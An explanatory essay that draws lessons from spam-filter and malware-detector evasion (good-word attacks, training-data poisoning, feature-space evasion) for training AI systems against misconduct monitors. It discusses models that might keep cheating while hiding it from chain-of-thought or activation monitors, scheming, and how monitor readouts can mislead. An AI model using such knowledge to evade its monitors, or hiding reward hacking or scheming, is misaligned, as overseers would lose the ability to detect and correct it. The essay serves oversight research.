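# What spam filters, malware detectors and adversarial examples teach about training AI systems against monitors

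## Detectors, evasion and the idea of training against a monitor

Training against a monitor means using a misconduct detector's verdicts to change the AI system it monitors. For example, a developer might train a language model to write code and use a second program to check its work for cheating. The developer gives flagged work a lower score, and training makes similar work less likely. The model may stop cheating, as the developer hopes, or it may keep cheating in ways the second program misses.

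Computer security has a long history of detectors that people learned to evade. Spam filters and antivirus programs worked well on the messages and files their makers had collected, but less well once spammers and malware writers adapted to them. How much this applies to AI training is disputed, because a model in training is a different kind of opponent from a spammer, and may not be an opponent at all.

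### Scores, thresholds and people who write for the filter

A detector gives each input a score and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. SpamBayes, a spam filter that Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, took as a case study, estimates how strongly each word in a message points to spam and combines the estimates into one score. It compares that score with two thresholds, so a message can come out as spam, legitimate or unsure. Most detectors make do with one threshold. Suppose such a filter handles 1,000 emails, 100 of them spam, with these results:

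| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The true positive rate is the share of bad cases that the filter flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of good cases that it flags by mistake, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Because the two rates have different denominators, a filter with a low false positive rate can still make many of its flags by mistake when bad cases are rare. In the table, a third of the 135 flags are mistakes, even though the false positive rate is only 5%.

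Moving a detector's threshold trades false positives against missed detections. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) measured this trade-off for a lie detector that uses a language model's internal state. The detector caught about 35% of lies with no false positives, and 99.8% with a false positive rate of 25%. False positives cost money to review, so whoever runs a detector has a reason to choose a threshold that lets more lies through.

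Both rates are averages over past cases. They carry over to new cases only if the new ones come from the same source in the same way, an assumption that statisticians call stationarity. Huang and colleagues start from the observation that opponents try to break this assumption. They describe a game in which the defender first picks a learning method. The opponent, who may know the method, then corrupts the data the detector learns from, alters the inputs the finished detector will receive, or does both. Altering the inputs so that a bad one passes is called evasion. For example, a spammer disguises telltale words or pads the message with innocent ones so that the advertisement still reaches the inbox.

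If spammers rewrite 80 of the 90 caught messages until they pass, the true positive rate in the example falls from 90% to 10%. Overall accuracy, the share of all email that the filter sorts correctly, falls much less, from 94.5% to 86.5%, so anyone who looked only at that figure would miss most of the damage. The original 90% was a correct measurement of the old spam, but it doesn't guarantee any minimum rate for messages that somebody has chosen because they score low.

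### Policies, rewards and what a monitor can read

A language model assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, a model that does this is called a policy. Training also needs a reward, a number for how good a response is. The reward can come from a fixed check, such as a set of tests that code must pass, or from a reward model, a second network trained to predict human preferences.

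*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic loop of sampling responses from the model, rating them, and optimising the model on the ratings. A policy-gradient method optimises the model by making responses that scored above average more likely and the others less likely. It makes many small changes to the model's parameters and draws fresh samples as it goes.

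Developers usually add a KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler, the names behind the measure), a cost for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of a fixed reference model. The reference is often the same model as it stood before this stage of training. As Cundy and Gleave write it, the quantity to maximise is

J = R − β · D_KL(π ‖ π₀)

where R is the reward, π the policy, π₀ the reference model, D_KL the distance between the two, and β the price of each unit of distance. For a single response, trainers estimate the distance by the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. A response to which the reference model gave a 1% chance and the trained policy gives 50% costs about 3.9β, since the natural logarithm of 50 is 3.9. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason for the penalty: a policy that maximises a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's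 errors. So the ordinary recipe already contains a precaution against something like evasion, and one with no counterpart in email, where nobody can charge a spammer for departing from last year's habits.

A monitor is a detector for misconduct by an AI system. Some monitors check only outputs, meaning final answers and actions such as the commands an AI agent runs on a computer. Others also check the chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write before they answer. A third kind checks activations, the numbers inside the network while it computes. These monitors are often probes, small classifiers that researchers fit to those numbers.

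*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to monitor a model's written reasoning. First, training on results rewards the final answer and shapes the reasoning only so far as it leads to a good one, so the reasoning can contain things that training would punish in an answer, including an intention to misbehave. Second, on hard tasks, transformers, the network design behind nearly all leading models, have to pass any long enough chain of step-by-step thinking through the text at some point, though the incriminating step may not be among those written down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that monitoring written reasoning will get harder as models scale, in part because better base models can solve more problems without writing the reasoning down.

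### Alarm, final test, training signal

The simplest use of a monitor is as an alarm. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for the company's internal traffic, starting with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews the agents' actions, then automated investigators, and finally people who respond. A flag leads to an inquiry or a block but does not change the model's parameters. Korbak and colleagues point out that an alarm can be worth having even at a high false positive rate if discarding a suspicious action and sampling another takes few resources.

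A monitor can also serve as a test at the end of training. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (Matt MacDermott, 2025) gives an example in which only 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model, one that behaves as its developers intend. In the example, 90% of aligned models pass the test and 90% of misaligned models fail it. Out of 100 ideas, ten yield aligned models, of which nine pass, and ninety yield misaligned models, of which nine also pass. A developer who tries ideas at random until a model passes will end up with an aligned one half the time.

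Suppose the developer builds the test into training as a penalty. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to get round, meaning that a tiny change to a failing model's parameters would make it pass without making it aligned. Training then finds that change, so every model passes and the chance of getting an aligned one drops back to about 10%. He compares this to a donor who wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker. If she asks passers-by to translate a sentence, the first to manage it probably speaks French. But if she puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, the first person to walk past will look up the translation, whether or not they speak French.

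The 50% follows from Bayes' rule. The 10% is less certain because it assumes that evasion is always the easier path, and MacDermott grants that nobody can be sure which path training will take. He also accepts that testing at the end helps little under worse assumptions. For example, if 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, the chance of success is 2%. One commenter added that the ideas on a real list would probably succeed or fail together, which makes trying another one less useful.

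A final test isn't fully separate from training either. If developers abandon a run or change its settings because of a bad result, they create some selection pressure against the test, much as researchers overfit to a test set they consult too often. Korbak and colleagues see a similar effect when developers use a reasoning monitor to find and fix loopholes in their training tasks over successive runs.

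When the monitor becomes a training signal, its flags change the model's parameters directly. The developer lowers the reward for a flagged response or relabels flagged examples in the training data. The flag is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the misconduct that the developer cares about. Cundy and Gleave cite Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". The forum post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) explains that after training on a proxy, well-behaved and badly behaved models would both be expected to score well on it, so the score is no longer useful as a test. This is the reason for having a held-out monitor, which developers keep out of training so that its results remain informative.

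The same post quotes an objection from Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, that all training applies pressure to some proxy, including the approval of human raters, so there needs to be a reason to single out monitors of reasoning or activations. Bronson Schoen answered that the reason is to keep a detector that isn't used in training. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the model's reasoning and then its activations, but if they train on the activations, they have no deeper level left to check. Nanda replied that "internals" covers many techniques, and that one may still work when another fails. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a response to MacDermott, likewise treats the question as which proxies are better used in training and which are better held in reserve.

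### The warning and the analogy with security

The best-known statement of this worry is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. An edited version is now available as *AGI Ruin* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. Yudkowsky wrote that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts selects partly for more aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect, and that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

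The first sentence describes a mixture and gives no proportions, though people often cite the passage as a prohibition. The email figures show why the proportions are hard to infer from the number of flags. Suppose a monitor has the same two rates, catching 90% of cheats and wrongly flagging 5% of honest answers, and checks 1,000 coding answers of which 100 are cheats. It flags 135. After a round of training against the monitor, it flags 55. All 100 cheats may still be there, with the monitor now catching only ten and raising the usual 45 false alarms. Or about six cheats may remain, with the monitor catching five and raising 50 false alarms.

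OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) includes a diagram of the same two possible outcomes. After training against scheming, in which a model hides its misaligned aims, the model has either stopped scheming or become better at it. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) reports this ambiguity in practice. Monitors that had passed the same accuracy test before training read near zero afterward, whether the model cheated on about a tenth of its coding tasks or on more than nine-tenths.

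The explicit comparison with attacks on machine-learning systems came in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit; the security researcher Nicholas Carlini has put a related warning to alignment researchers. FAR.AI's argument starts from the fact that most plans for aligning a main AI system rely on helper systems to train or check it. The helpers are themselves machine-learning models, and such models have flaws that a determined search can find. Even KataGo, a Go program of superhuman strength, lost 97% of its games to an opponent that researchers had trained to exploit it, with less than 14% of the computing power that went into KataGo. A main system will exploit a flawed helper, the argument goes, when it has both the ability and the incentive. FAR.AI rated the two for five approaches:

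| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight (AI systems help people judge work that is hard to judge alone) | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning (the model copies demonstrations) | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification (an imitator consults copies of itself, and a new model learns from the result) | High | Low | Medium |
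| Auditing tools (tests and inspection of the model) | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The ability to fool the helper depends on how much computing power is available to search for a flaw and how much is known about the helper, from a rough idea of its design to full access to its parameters. The incentive to do so depends mainly on how the helper's verdict is used. In both high-risk rows the verdict is the training signal, so fooling the helper is one way to earn reward. For the same reason, a monitor moves from the bottom row of the table to the top when its owner starts training on its flags, even though the monitor itself has not changed.

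FAR.AI calls the ratings subjective, and they fit poorly with experience. Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model gets the worst rating, yet it is a standard part of how developers make chat models. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that the results are fairly well aligned in most contexts, with cheating on long tasks as an important exception. Evidently, training does not always exploit a helper that it could exploit, or does not exploit it badly enough to spoil the result.

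FAR.AI also remarks that the "adversary" in practice may be a fairly stupid optimisation process, such as the gradient descent that adjusts a network's parameters. The comparison with security is most open to question here. A spammer wants to sell something before any filter exists, and a better filter changes what he writes but not what he wants. A policy in training may have no settled aim, and the monitor's flags help shape which habits it acquires. A penalty applied early enough might stop it from learning to cheat at all. If the model already cheats and sometimes hides it, the same penalty might teach it to hide its cheating every time.

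## Spam filters

Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* describes the early exchanges between spammers and filters. Filters blocked stock subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!" and then words such as "viagra". Spammers responded by writing "v.ia.g.ra" and putting invisible HTML comments in the middle of words. Some filters then stripped out the stray punctuation and counted it as further evidence of spam, so the disguise could make a message easier to catch. Spam also changed for reasons other than evasion. In April 2003, a craze for playing cards showing Iraq's most wanted men filled inboxes with words that soon stopped predicting spam because the craze ended.

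### One weight per word

The most popular text filter of that period was naive Bayes. It learns from messages that people have already sorted into spam and legitimate mail, and for each word it compares how often the word occurs in the two piles. The logarithm of that ratio is the word's weight, which is positive for words more common in spam and negative for words more common in legitimate mail. A message's score is

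score = ln [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ ln [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

with one term in the sum for each word in the message. The part before the sum gives the odds of spam before anyone looks at the words, and it is zero if half of all mail is spam. The method is "naive" because it treats words as independent pieces of evidence, which is what allows the filter to add up their weights.

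Suppose half of all mail is spam and a message contains three telling words, with these invented frequencies:

| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | 30% | 5% | 6 | 1.79 |
| click | 25% | 5% | 5 | 1.61 |
| pills | 8% | 0.2% | 40 | 3.69 |

The message in the table scores 7.09, which means odds of 1,200 to 1 that it is spam. The score needed to block a message depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) gives a filter 1 point for each correct verdict and takes away 1 for delivering a spam message. In one setting, it takes away 100 for blocking a legitimate message. Compared with delivering, blocking then gains 2 points if the message is spam and loses 101 if it is not. The filter should therefore block only at odds above 50.5 to 1, a score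 of 3.92, which this message far exceeds.

Now the spammer adds two words. "Attached" occurs in 2% of spam and 16% of legitimate mail, for a weight of −2.08, and "Tuesday" occurs in 2% and 8%, for a weight of −1.39. The score falls to 3.62 and the filter delivers the message. The filter still calculates a 97% chance that the message is spam, but this is just below the threshold, which is set high because blocking legitimate mail does so much harm. The advertisement hasn't changed, and the recipient may never notice the extra words, since spammers make them invisible or inconspicuous on the screen.

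When a filter adds up the weights of the words in a message, words typical of legitimate mail can offset words typical of spam, wherever they appear. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, tried to prevent this by dividing each email into segments and blocking it if any segment looked like spam. Their filter resisted added words better than filters that score the whole message. The simplest version splits the email in half, and they acknowledged that a spammer could get around it by changing where the added words go. They also describe an experiment by Webb and colleagues on about a million messages. Four kinds of filter were up to 98% accurate on ordinary mail, but only 50% to 75% accurate on spam that the researchers had mixed with passages from legitimate messages.

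### The cheapest sufficient disguise

Dalvi and colleagues treated filtering as a game. The spammer starts with a message x and can change it into x′ at a cost W(x, x′), which may stand for effort or for lost persuasiveness. Getting a blocked message delivered is worth ΔU to him. His best strategy is to find the cheapest altered version that the filter would deliver, and to send it only if

W(x, x′) < ΔU

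Otherwise he sends the original. If each added word carries a penalty of 1 and delivery is worth 20, the two words in the example are well worth adding. But if no available word lowers the score by more than 2.08, twenty words lower it by at most 42, so the spammer doesn't alter any message that scores more than 42 above the threshold. When all words carry the same penalty, he adds the words that lower the score most first. When penalties differ, finding the set with the smallest total penalty is a version of the knapsack problem, which is hard to solve exactly but easy to approximate closely.

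The filter's designer can work through the same reasoning. For each incoming message x′, the improved filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that a rational spammer would have turned into x′:

P(x′ | spam, after disguise) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x that he would send as x′

A message just under the threshold that contains several very innocent words now counts as more suspicious, because a blatant advertisement would look like that if a spammer disguised it with as little effort as possible. The probabilities for legitimate mail don't change, on the assumption that honest senders don't write to get past filters.

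Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list had received. Delivery was worth 20 to the spammer. Each added or replaced word cost him 1, or, in another version, each added character cost 0.1. With a penalty of 10 for blocking a legitimate message, the two filters missed these numbers of spam messages:

| What the spammer could do | Missed by ordinary naive Bayes | Missed by the filter that anticipated him |
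|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not applicable |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding twenty words to each spam message got all the spam past the ordinary filter, but a filter built to account for such additions did about as well as if nobody had tampered with the mail. It also blocked fewer legitimate messages by mistake, at most one compared with the ordinary filter's two. Spammers in the model rarely send blatant spam undisguised, so a message that looks like blatant spam is more likely to be a legitimate one that happens to contain words typical of spam.

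This recovery depends on generous assumptions. The spammer knows every weight in the filter but wrongly believes that the designer doesn't anticipate him, and the designer knows both this and the spammer's costs. When Dalvi and colleagues repeated the game, with the spammer fitting a new naive Bayes model to the filter's classifications each round, the filter's results alternated between two levels instead of settling. Words that spammers added in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the spammers dropped them. The words then looked legitimate again, and the spammers went back to using them. In every round, the filter designed to anticipate the spammer did better than the plain one.

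### Good words, with and without feedback

Real spammers can't read a filter's weights. In 2002 Paul Graham, whose essays popularised Bayesian filtering, argued that this protected the recipient, because the most innocent words in anyone's mail are their friends' names and the vocabulary of their work. These words differ from person to person, and a spammer has no way to learn them. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, reviewed the early evidence, including his own test in which only 0.04% of messages padded with random words got through. He did beat the filter when he had feedback. He sent a single user 10,000 messages, each containing random words and a remote image that reported back if the message had arrived, and found a small set of words that got messages through. Switching off remote images defeats this attack.

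Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), ran the comparison on a much larger scale. They trained filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and tested them on 10,000 later messages to other users. These were shared filters with one set of weights for everybody, so Graham's argument about personal vocabulary gave them little protection. One was naive Bayes. The other was a maximum entropy filter, also known as logistic regression, which adds up weights in the same way but chooses them to separate the two classes as well as possible. Lowd and Meek set both to a false positive rate of 10%, which is high, partly because users had mislabelled some of the mail. They then estimated how many added words would get half of the currently blocked spam delivered:

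| How the sender chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | made things worse | made things worse |
| Most frequent words in ordinary English (best of four collections) | 898 | 845 |
| Words much more frequent in ordinary English than in spam (best of four collections) | 112 | 149 |
| Test messages, taking the first good words found | 59, after 3,083 tests | 20, after 4,262 tests |
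| Test messages, searching for the best words | 29, after 61,982 tests | 9, after 68,987 tests |

Adding random words backfired because so many spammers had already tried it that unusual dictionary words had become a sign of spam. Choosing words by comparing public collections of text with a public archive of spam worked far better and required no contact with the filter, but the best collection depended on the type of filter. Newswire articles were the best source against naive Bayes and the worst against maximum entropy, where the sender had to add 735 words.

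A sender who can test messages against the filter can find good words without guessing. He starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers, and changes one into the other a word at a time until the filter's decision changes. The last two versions differ by a single word and usually lie close to the filter's threshold. He then tests each dictionary word by adding it on its own to the blocked version, and any word that gets the message delivered is a good one. Finding the best words takes more tests, because he has to weigh good words against spammy ones to rank them. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 test messages reasonable for reaching 10 million inboxes, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

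Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* (2005) proved that this approach works against any filter that adds up weights for the presence or absence of words. A sender who can test messages can always find a disguise that uses at most twice the minimum number of word changes, and the number of tests needed grows only polynomially with the size of the vocabulary. In general, however, it is computationally intractable to work out even whether a given word counts for or against a message. A sender can therefore find such a disguise without learning most of how the filter works.

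At the same false positive rate, maximum entropy missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but a sender with feedback needed only about a third as many words to beat it. Choosing between the two filters by accuracy would therefore have favored the one that was easier for such a sender to beat. Maximum entropy gave some words very large weights. The word it weighted most heavily toward legitimate mail could move a typical blocked message 63% of the way to being delivered, against 13% for the equivalent word in naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek retrained maximum entropy with a stronger preference for small weights, the attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to beat than naive Bayes. They expected that pushing the weights down further would reduce accuracy on ordinary mail. For senders without feedback, naive Bayes was somewhat easier to beat.

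### Retraining on mail that spammers write

The only effective remedy Lowd and Meek found was to retrain the filter often. They disguised each spam message by adding words from their attacks' word lists until it got through or had 100 extra words. Before retraining, this cut the amount of spam blocked by 63% to 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. They then retrained both filters on a batch of disguised messages, duplicated to give them more influence. Against new spam with the same kinds of disguise, both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attack.

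In the test, the sender apparently had no chance to probe the retrained filter for a new list of words. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that owners can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. Retraining therefore turned the problem into a race without making the filter hard to beat at any particular moment.

Retraining also uses data that the opponent helped to write. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) exploited this in SpamBayes, the filter with an "unsure" category between spam and legitimate mail. Their attacker sends spam filled with ordinary words, which the victim correctly labels as spam and includes in the next retraining. The filter then treats ordinary words as signs of spam and starts to misclassify legitimate mail. When this happens often enough, the victim turns the filter off or goes through the spam folder by hand, and sees the advertisements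 either way.

Nelson and colleagues made a spam filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail, enough for them to judge it unusable, by including about 100 attack emails in a training set of 10,000 messages. The attack emails were made up of the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups. They were only 1% of the messages, but that understates the attacker's influence because they were so long. At 2%, they contained 6.4 times as many words as the rest of the training set combined. The researchers also tested an attack on particular emails, which a dishonest contractor might use to block competitors' bids by sending spam full of their names. When the attacker sent 300 such emails and correctly guessed 30% of the words in the target message, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of targets.

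One proposed defence checks each new message before the filter trains on it. It trains small filters with and without the message and compares their results on a sample of known mail. In a small experiment, this caught every attack email stuffed with dictionary words and rejected no ordinary spam. It failed against attacks aimed at particular emails, because those harm a future message that isn't in the sample. Another defence reset the filter's thresholds after each retraining. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder but moved almost all spam into the "unsure" category.

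Poisoning isn't always so easy. Graham-Cumming used messages that each contained a single made-up word to attack a filter that retrained itself on its own classifications. He needed 341,700 of them to lower the share of spam it caught from 99.8% to just under 97%.

### What kept email usable

*An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering* (Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, 2000) concluded that the method needed "additional safety nets" to be viable in practice. Most of the safety nets that large providers later built depend little on the wording of messages.

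The fullest insider account is *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto* (2014) by Mike Hearn, who spent about four and a half years on Gmail's abuse team. According to Hearn, Gmail first used SpamAssassin, an open-source filter, but Google soon found it inadequate and built a reputation system. Each sending domain had a score from 0 to 100, and a score of 70 meant that about 30% of its mail was probably spam. The scores were moving averages based on the filter's own classifications and on users' clicks on "report spam" or "not spam", which counted for much more. Google later gave reputations to other features, such as the websites a message linked to, and let a bad reputation spread from one feature to another. For example, a new address that sent mail with a known bad link got a bad reputation too. A spammer therefore had to replace everything at once, because one unchanged feature could give the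 rest a bad reputation.

User reports gave the filter new labels from people who had received the message and knew whether they wanted it. However well a spammer imitated legitimate wording, some recipients would still report the message because they didn't want it. A monitor of AI systems can be corrected this way only if somebody can find out afterwards what the system really did.

How quickly the filter updated mattered as much as the labels did. Gmail's first reputation system took hours to update, so spammers could finish a mailing before it caught up. Google replaced it with one that updated continuously, and Hearn considered even a three-minute delay too slow. Spammers also manipulated the reports by opening accounts and marking their own mail as "not spam".

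Google responded by making accounts harder to obtain. It built programs to detect automated sign-ups and required users who looked suspicious to confirm a phone number. The black-market price of a thousand Gmail accounts rose from about $25 to about $100. Hearn thought it could hardly go higher, because at that price spammers could profitably buy SIM cards and use up their phone numbers. Dalvi and colleagues' cost condition explains why such a modest price helps. A provider can't charge spammers for choosing different words, but it can raise the price of accounts, addresses and domains until a mailing costs more than it earns.

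Spammers also have to keep some features of a message intact. An advertisement needs a working link to a shop, and when spammers broke up their links and asked readers to put them back together, too few readers did and profits fell. Hearn adds that filters rely heavily on keeping secret which other features they use. Lowd and Meek's results suggest that secrecy alone would not last long against someone who can send test messages, but at Gmail each test could also use up an account or address the spammer had paid for.

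A filter that uses reputation needs some way to tell who sent a message. One way is the source's internet address. The blog *Internet and e-mail policy and practice* calls filtering by the reputation of that address one of the oldest techniques and still one of the most effective. It works even on encrypted mail that the provider can't read. Three newer standards tie messages to domains. With SPF, the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature from the sending domain. DMARC checks that the authenticated domain matches the one in the visible "From" line, and lets the owner tell recipients what to do with mail that fails.

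Authentication establishes who is responsible for a message, but not whether it is honest. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) describes a fraud campaign on 1 June 2026 that reached more than 67,000 users at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. The attacker used a properly configured domain and Amazon's bulk email service, so the messages passed SPF and DKIM. They asked the recipient to reply and contained no link or attachment for a scanner to examine.

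Providers therefore also limit what identified senders can do. *AI-powered spam filtering protecting an email inbox*, by the unsubscribe service Leave Me Alone, summarizes Google's rules for bulk senders. Google tells them to keep spam complaints below 0.1% of their mail and to avoid reaching 0.3%. They must also offer one-click unsubscribing from marketing mail. Under such rules, how much a sender can mail depends on whether recipients want the messages, regardless of how they are worded.

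Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*, an undated page, reports that Google blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, including nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. If both figures hold, at most about 10,000 spam emails a minute get through. But the percentage is an average over all spam, much of it crude. Hearn recalls that botnets, networks of hijacked computers, sent enormous volumes of spam that was also the easiest to filter. A filter could therefore block 99.9% of all spam and still miss a large share of the messages carefully adapted to evade it. The page also gives no false positive rate.

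Microsoft counted 7.6 billion phishing emails in the second quarter of 2026, with the monthly number falling from 2.7 billion in April to 2.4 billion in June. Its next quarterly report, as a security news aggregator reproduced it, gives 7.3 billion for July to September, with a jump to nearly 3 billion in September. One of the steepest falls came from an operation Microsoft led in March 2026 against Tycoon2FA, a service that rented out phishing tools, rather than from filtering. Phishing linked to the service fell from an average of 15.1 million messages a month in late 2025 to 1.2 million in June. Fraudulent calls through Microsoft Teams, which email filters don't cover, rose to nearly ten times their mid-2025 level.

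### Spam written by language models

Language models let spammers reword emails with almost no effort. Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda estimated that by April 2025 models wrote at least half of the spam in Barracuda's data. They calibrated their detectors on emails from before the release of ChatGPT, which people had almost certainly written. The lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly use AI to remove typos and grammatical errors, and have not changed their strategies. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) adds that attackers seem to be testing different wordings to see which get past defences. This is the same test-message attack as in 2005, except that attackers now vary whole paragraphs instead of single words.

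Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, measured how much rewording helps, and their experiment also separates the text of a message from the evidence around it. They took old spam that SpamAssassin caught and asked GPT-3.5 to make it less aggressive and replace spam-like words while keeping all the links. Each rewritten email cost about 0.17 cents. They ran the test once with the original headers, the technical lines that record a message's origin and route, and once with nearly all of the headers removed:

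| | Original headers | Headers mostly removed |
|---|---|---|
| Spam missed before any rewording | 38.3% | 91% |
| Caught spam that passed after word-by-word replacement | 0.4% | 0% |
| Caught spam that passed after rewording by GPT-3.5 | 9.4% | 73.7% |

Without headers, the filter missed most spam even before anyone reworded it, and after rewording it let through nearly three-quarters of the spam it had caught. With headers, it still caught more than 90% of the reworded messages. The text classifier was about as easy to fool as the work from 2005 would suggest, and most of the protection came from the headers, which the rewording didn't change.

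The experiment is limited because the second column rests on only 137 reworded messages, the spam was almost 20 years old, and SpamAssassin ran with its default settings. The 9.4% may also make the filter look better than it is, since a spammer today would choose clean headers as well as clean wording, as the sender of the June 2026 campaign did.

Text classifiers have improved too. 9to5Google's *Gmail's latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024) reports that a language model trained on phishing, malware and spam helps Gmail block 20% more spam than before. The model also reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day, so part of its contribution is using those reports faster. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* credits the company's new protections with a 35% drop from a year earlier in the scams that users reported in their inboxes. Neither percentage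 separately measures how well the model judges wording that a spammer has tested against it.

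## Malware detectors

Malware writers have less freedom than spammers. A spammer can reword an advertisement almost at will because readers will still understand it, but an altered malware file must still run and must steal, spy or destroy as it did before. Whether a detector can withstand an attack depends largely on how much of what it measures the writer can change without breaking the program.

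### Three ways to recognise malware

The oldest kind of detector looks for signatures, which are patterns found in known malware. For example, the sample virus in Cohen's *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) puts the number 1234567 on the first line of every program it infects, so that it can skip those programs later. Users could protect themselves by refusing to run any file that starts with that number. Anyone who knew about the check could get past it by changing the number to 123456.

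Learned static classifiers examine a file without running it. They extract features, such as the library functions the file uses, the permissions it requests and the text it contains, and learn from labelled files how to combine these features into a score. Unlike signatures, these classifiers can flag a program that nobody has seen before.

Behavioural detectors record what a program does when it runs, either on the user's computer or in a sandbox, an isolated machine for testing suspicious files. They log which files the program opens, which other programs it starts and which system settings it changes, but they can't log what it has yet to do. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) describes a virus that does nothing but spread until a set date, then freezes the system.

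### Why no detector can be perfect

Cohen defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by altering them to include a copy of itself, possibly a modified one. Suppose somebody had a procedure D that could examine any program and always report correctly whether it is a virus. A programmer could then write a program C that runs D on C itself and does the opposite of what D predicts:

- If D reports that C is a virus, C infects nothing, so it is not a virus.
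- If D reports that C is not a virus, C infects other programs, so it is one.

D is wrong in both cases, so no procedure can be right about every program. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable. Cohen extended the argument to behaviour with the example of a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable programs. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself fits his definition of a virus, although this is a normal use. Whether it does anything harmful depends on its input, and judging every input correctly would again require a perfect procedure, as D was supposed to be.

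The proof rules out only a detector that never makes a mistake. It sets no minimum error rate for the programs people write, and it leaves open how hard an evasive program is to find. Cohen noted that no single detector can catch every virus, although some detector can catch any particular one. He suggested flagging events that are rare in normal use and accepting some false alarms and misses, but added that an attacker who knew the threshold for flagging could stay below it.

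### Changing the numbers and changing the program

A static classifier scores a list of numbers, so an attacker can begin by working out which numbers would get a low score. The attacker then needs a working program that produces them. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out the difference formally. If a program z has the feature list x, and δ is the change that the attacker would like to make to x, then the altered program z′ usually has the features

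φ(z′) = x + δ + η

where φ is the step that turns a program into features and η stands for side effects. For example, a new function call needs valid inputs and supporting code, and these bring features of their own that may raise or lower the score.

A real attack must also meet four conditions. The attacker must have some way to make the edits, the program must behave as before, it must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the edits must survive automatic clean-up, such as the removal of code that never runs. If no permitted change to the numbers would fool the classifier, no real edit will either. But finding a change to the numbers that fools the classifier guarantees that a real edit exists only when the attacker can set every feature freely, as someone editing an image can set each pixel.

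PDF documents come close to that favourable case, at least for additions. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper they first presented in 2013, attacked classifiers that count how often about 100 structural keywords occur in a file. Removing an object from a PDF can corrupt it, but adding one is easy. They therefore looked for the list x that solves

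minimise g(x), subject to x ≥ x⁰ and d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where g is the classifier's score, x⁰ the original keyword counts, and d the number of keywords added. The first condition allows only additions and the second limits how many.

The experiment used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, half for training and half for testing, with thresholds that gave a false positive rate of 0.5%. A linear classifier, which adds up weights as the spam filters did, missed almost every malicious file after the attacker made 5 to 10 additions to each. The attacker needed little inside knowledge, because Biggio and colleagues could train a substitute classifier on only 100 files labelled by the target, and attacks on the substitute worked nearly as well on the target.

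Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade because the attack's search method was poor. It changed a file in whichever direction lowered the network's score, but for most malicious files small changes barely affected the score, so the search stopped almost at once. Biggio and colleagues then added a term to the objective that favoured resemblance to known harmless files. This gave the search a direction, and evasion became far more successful.

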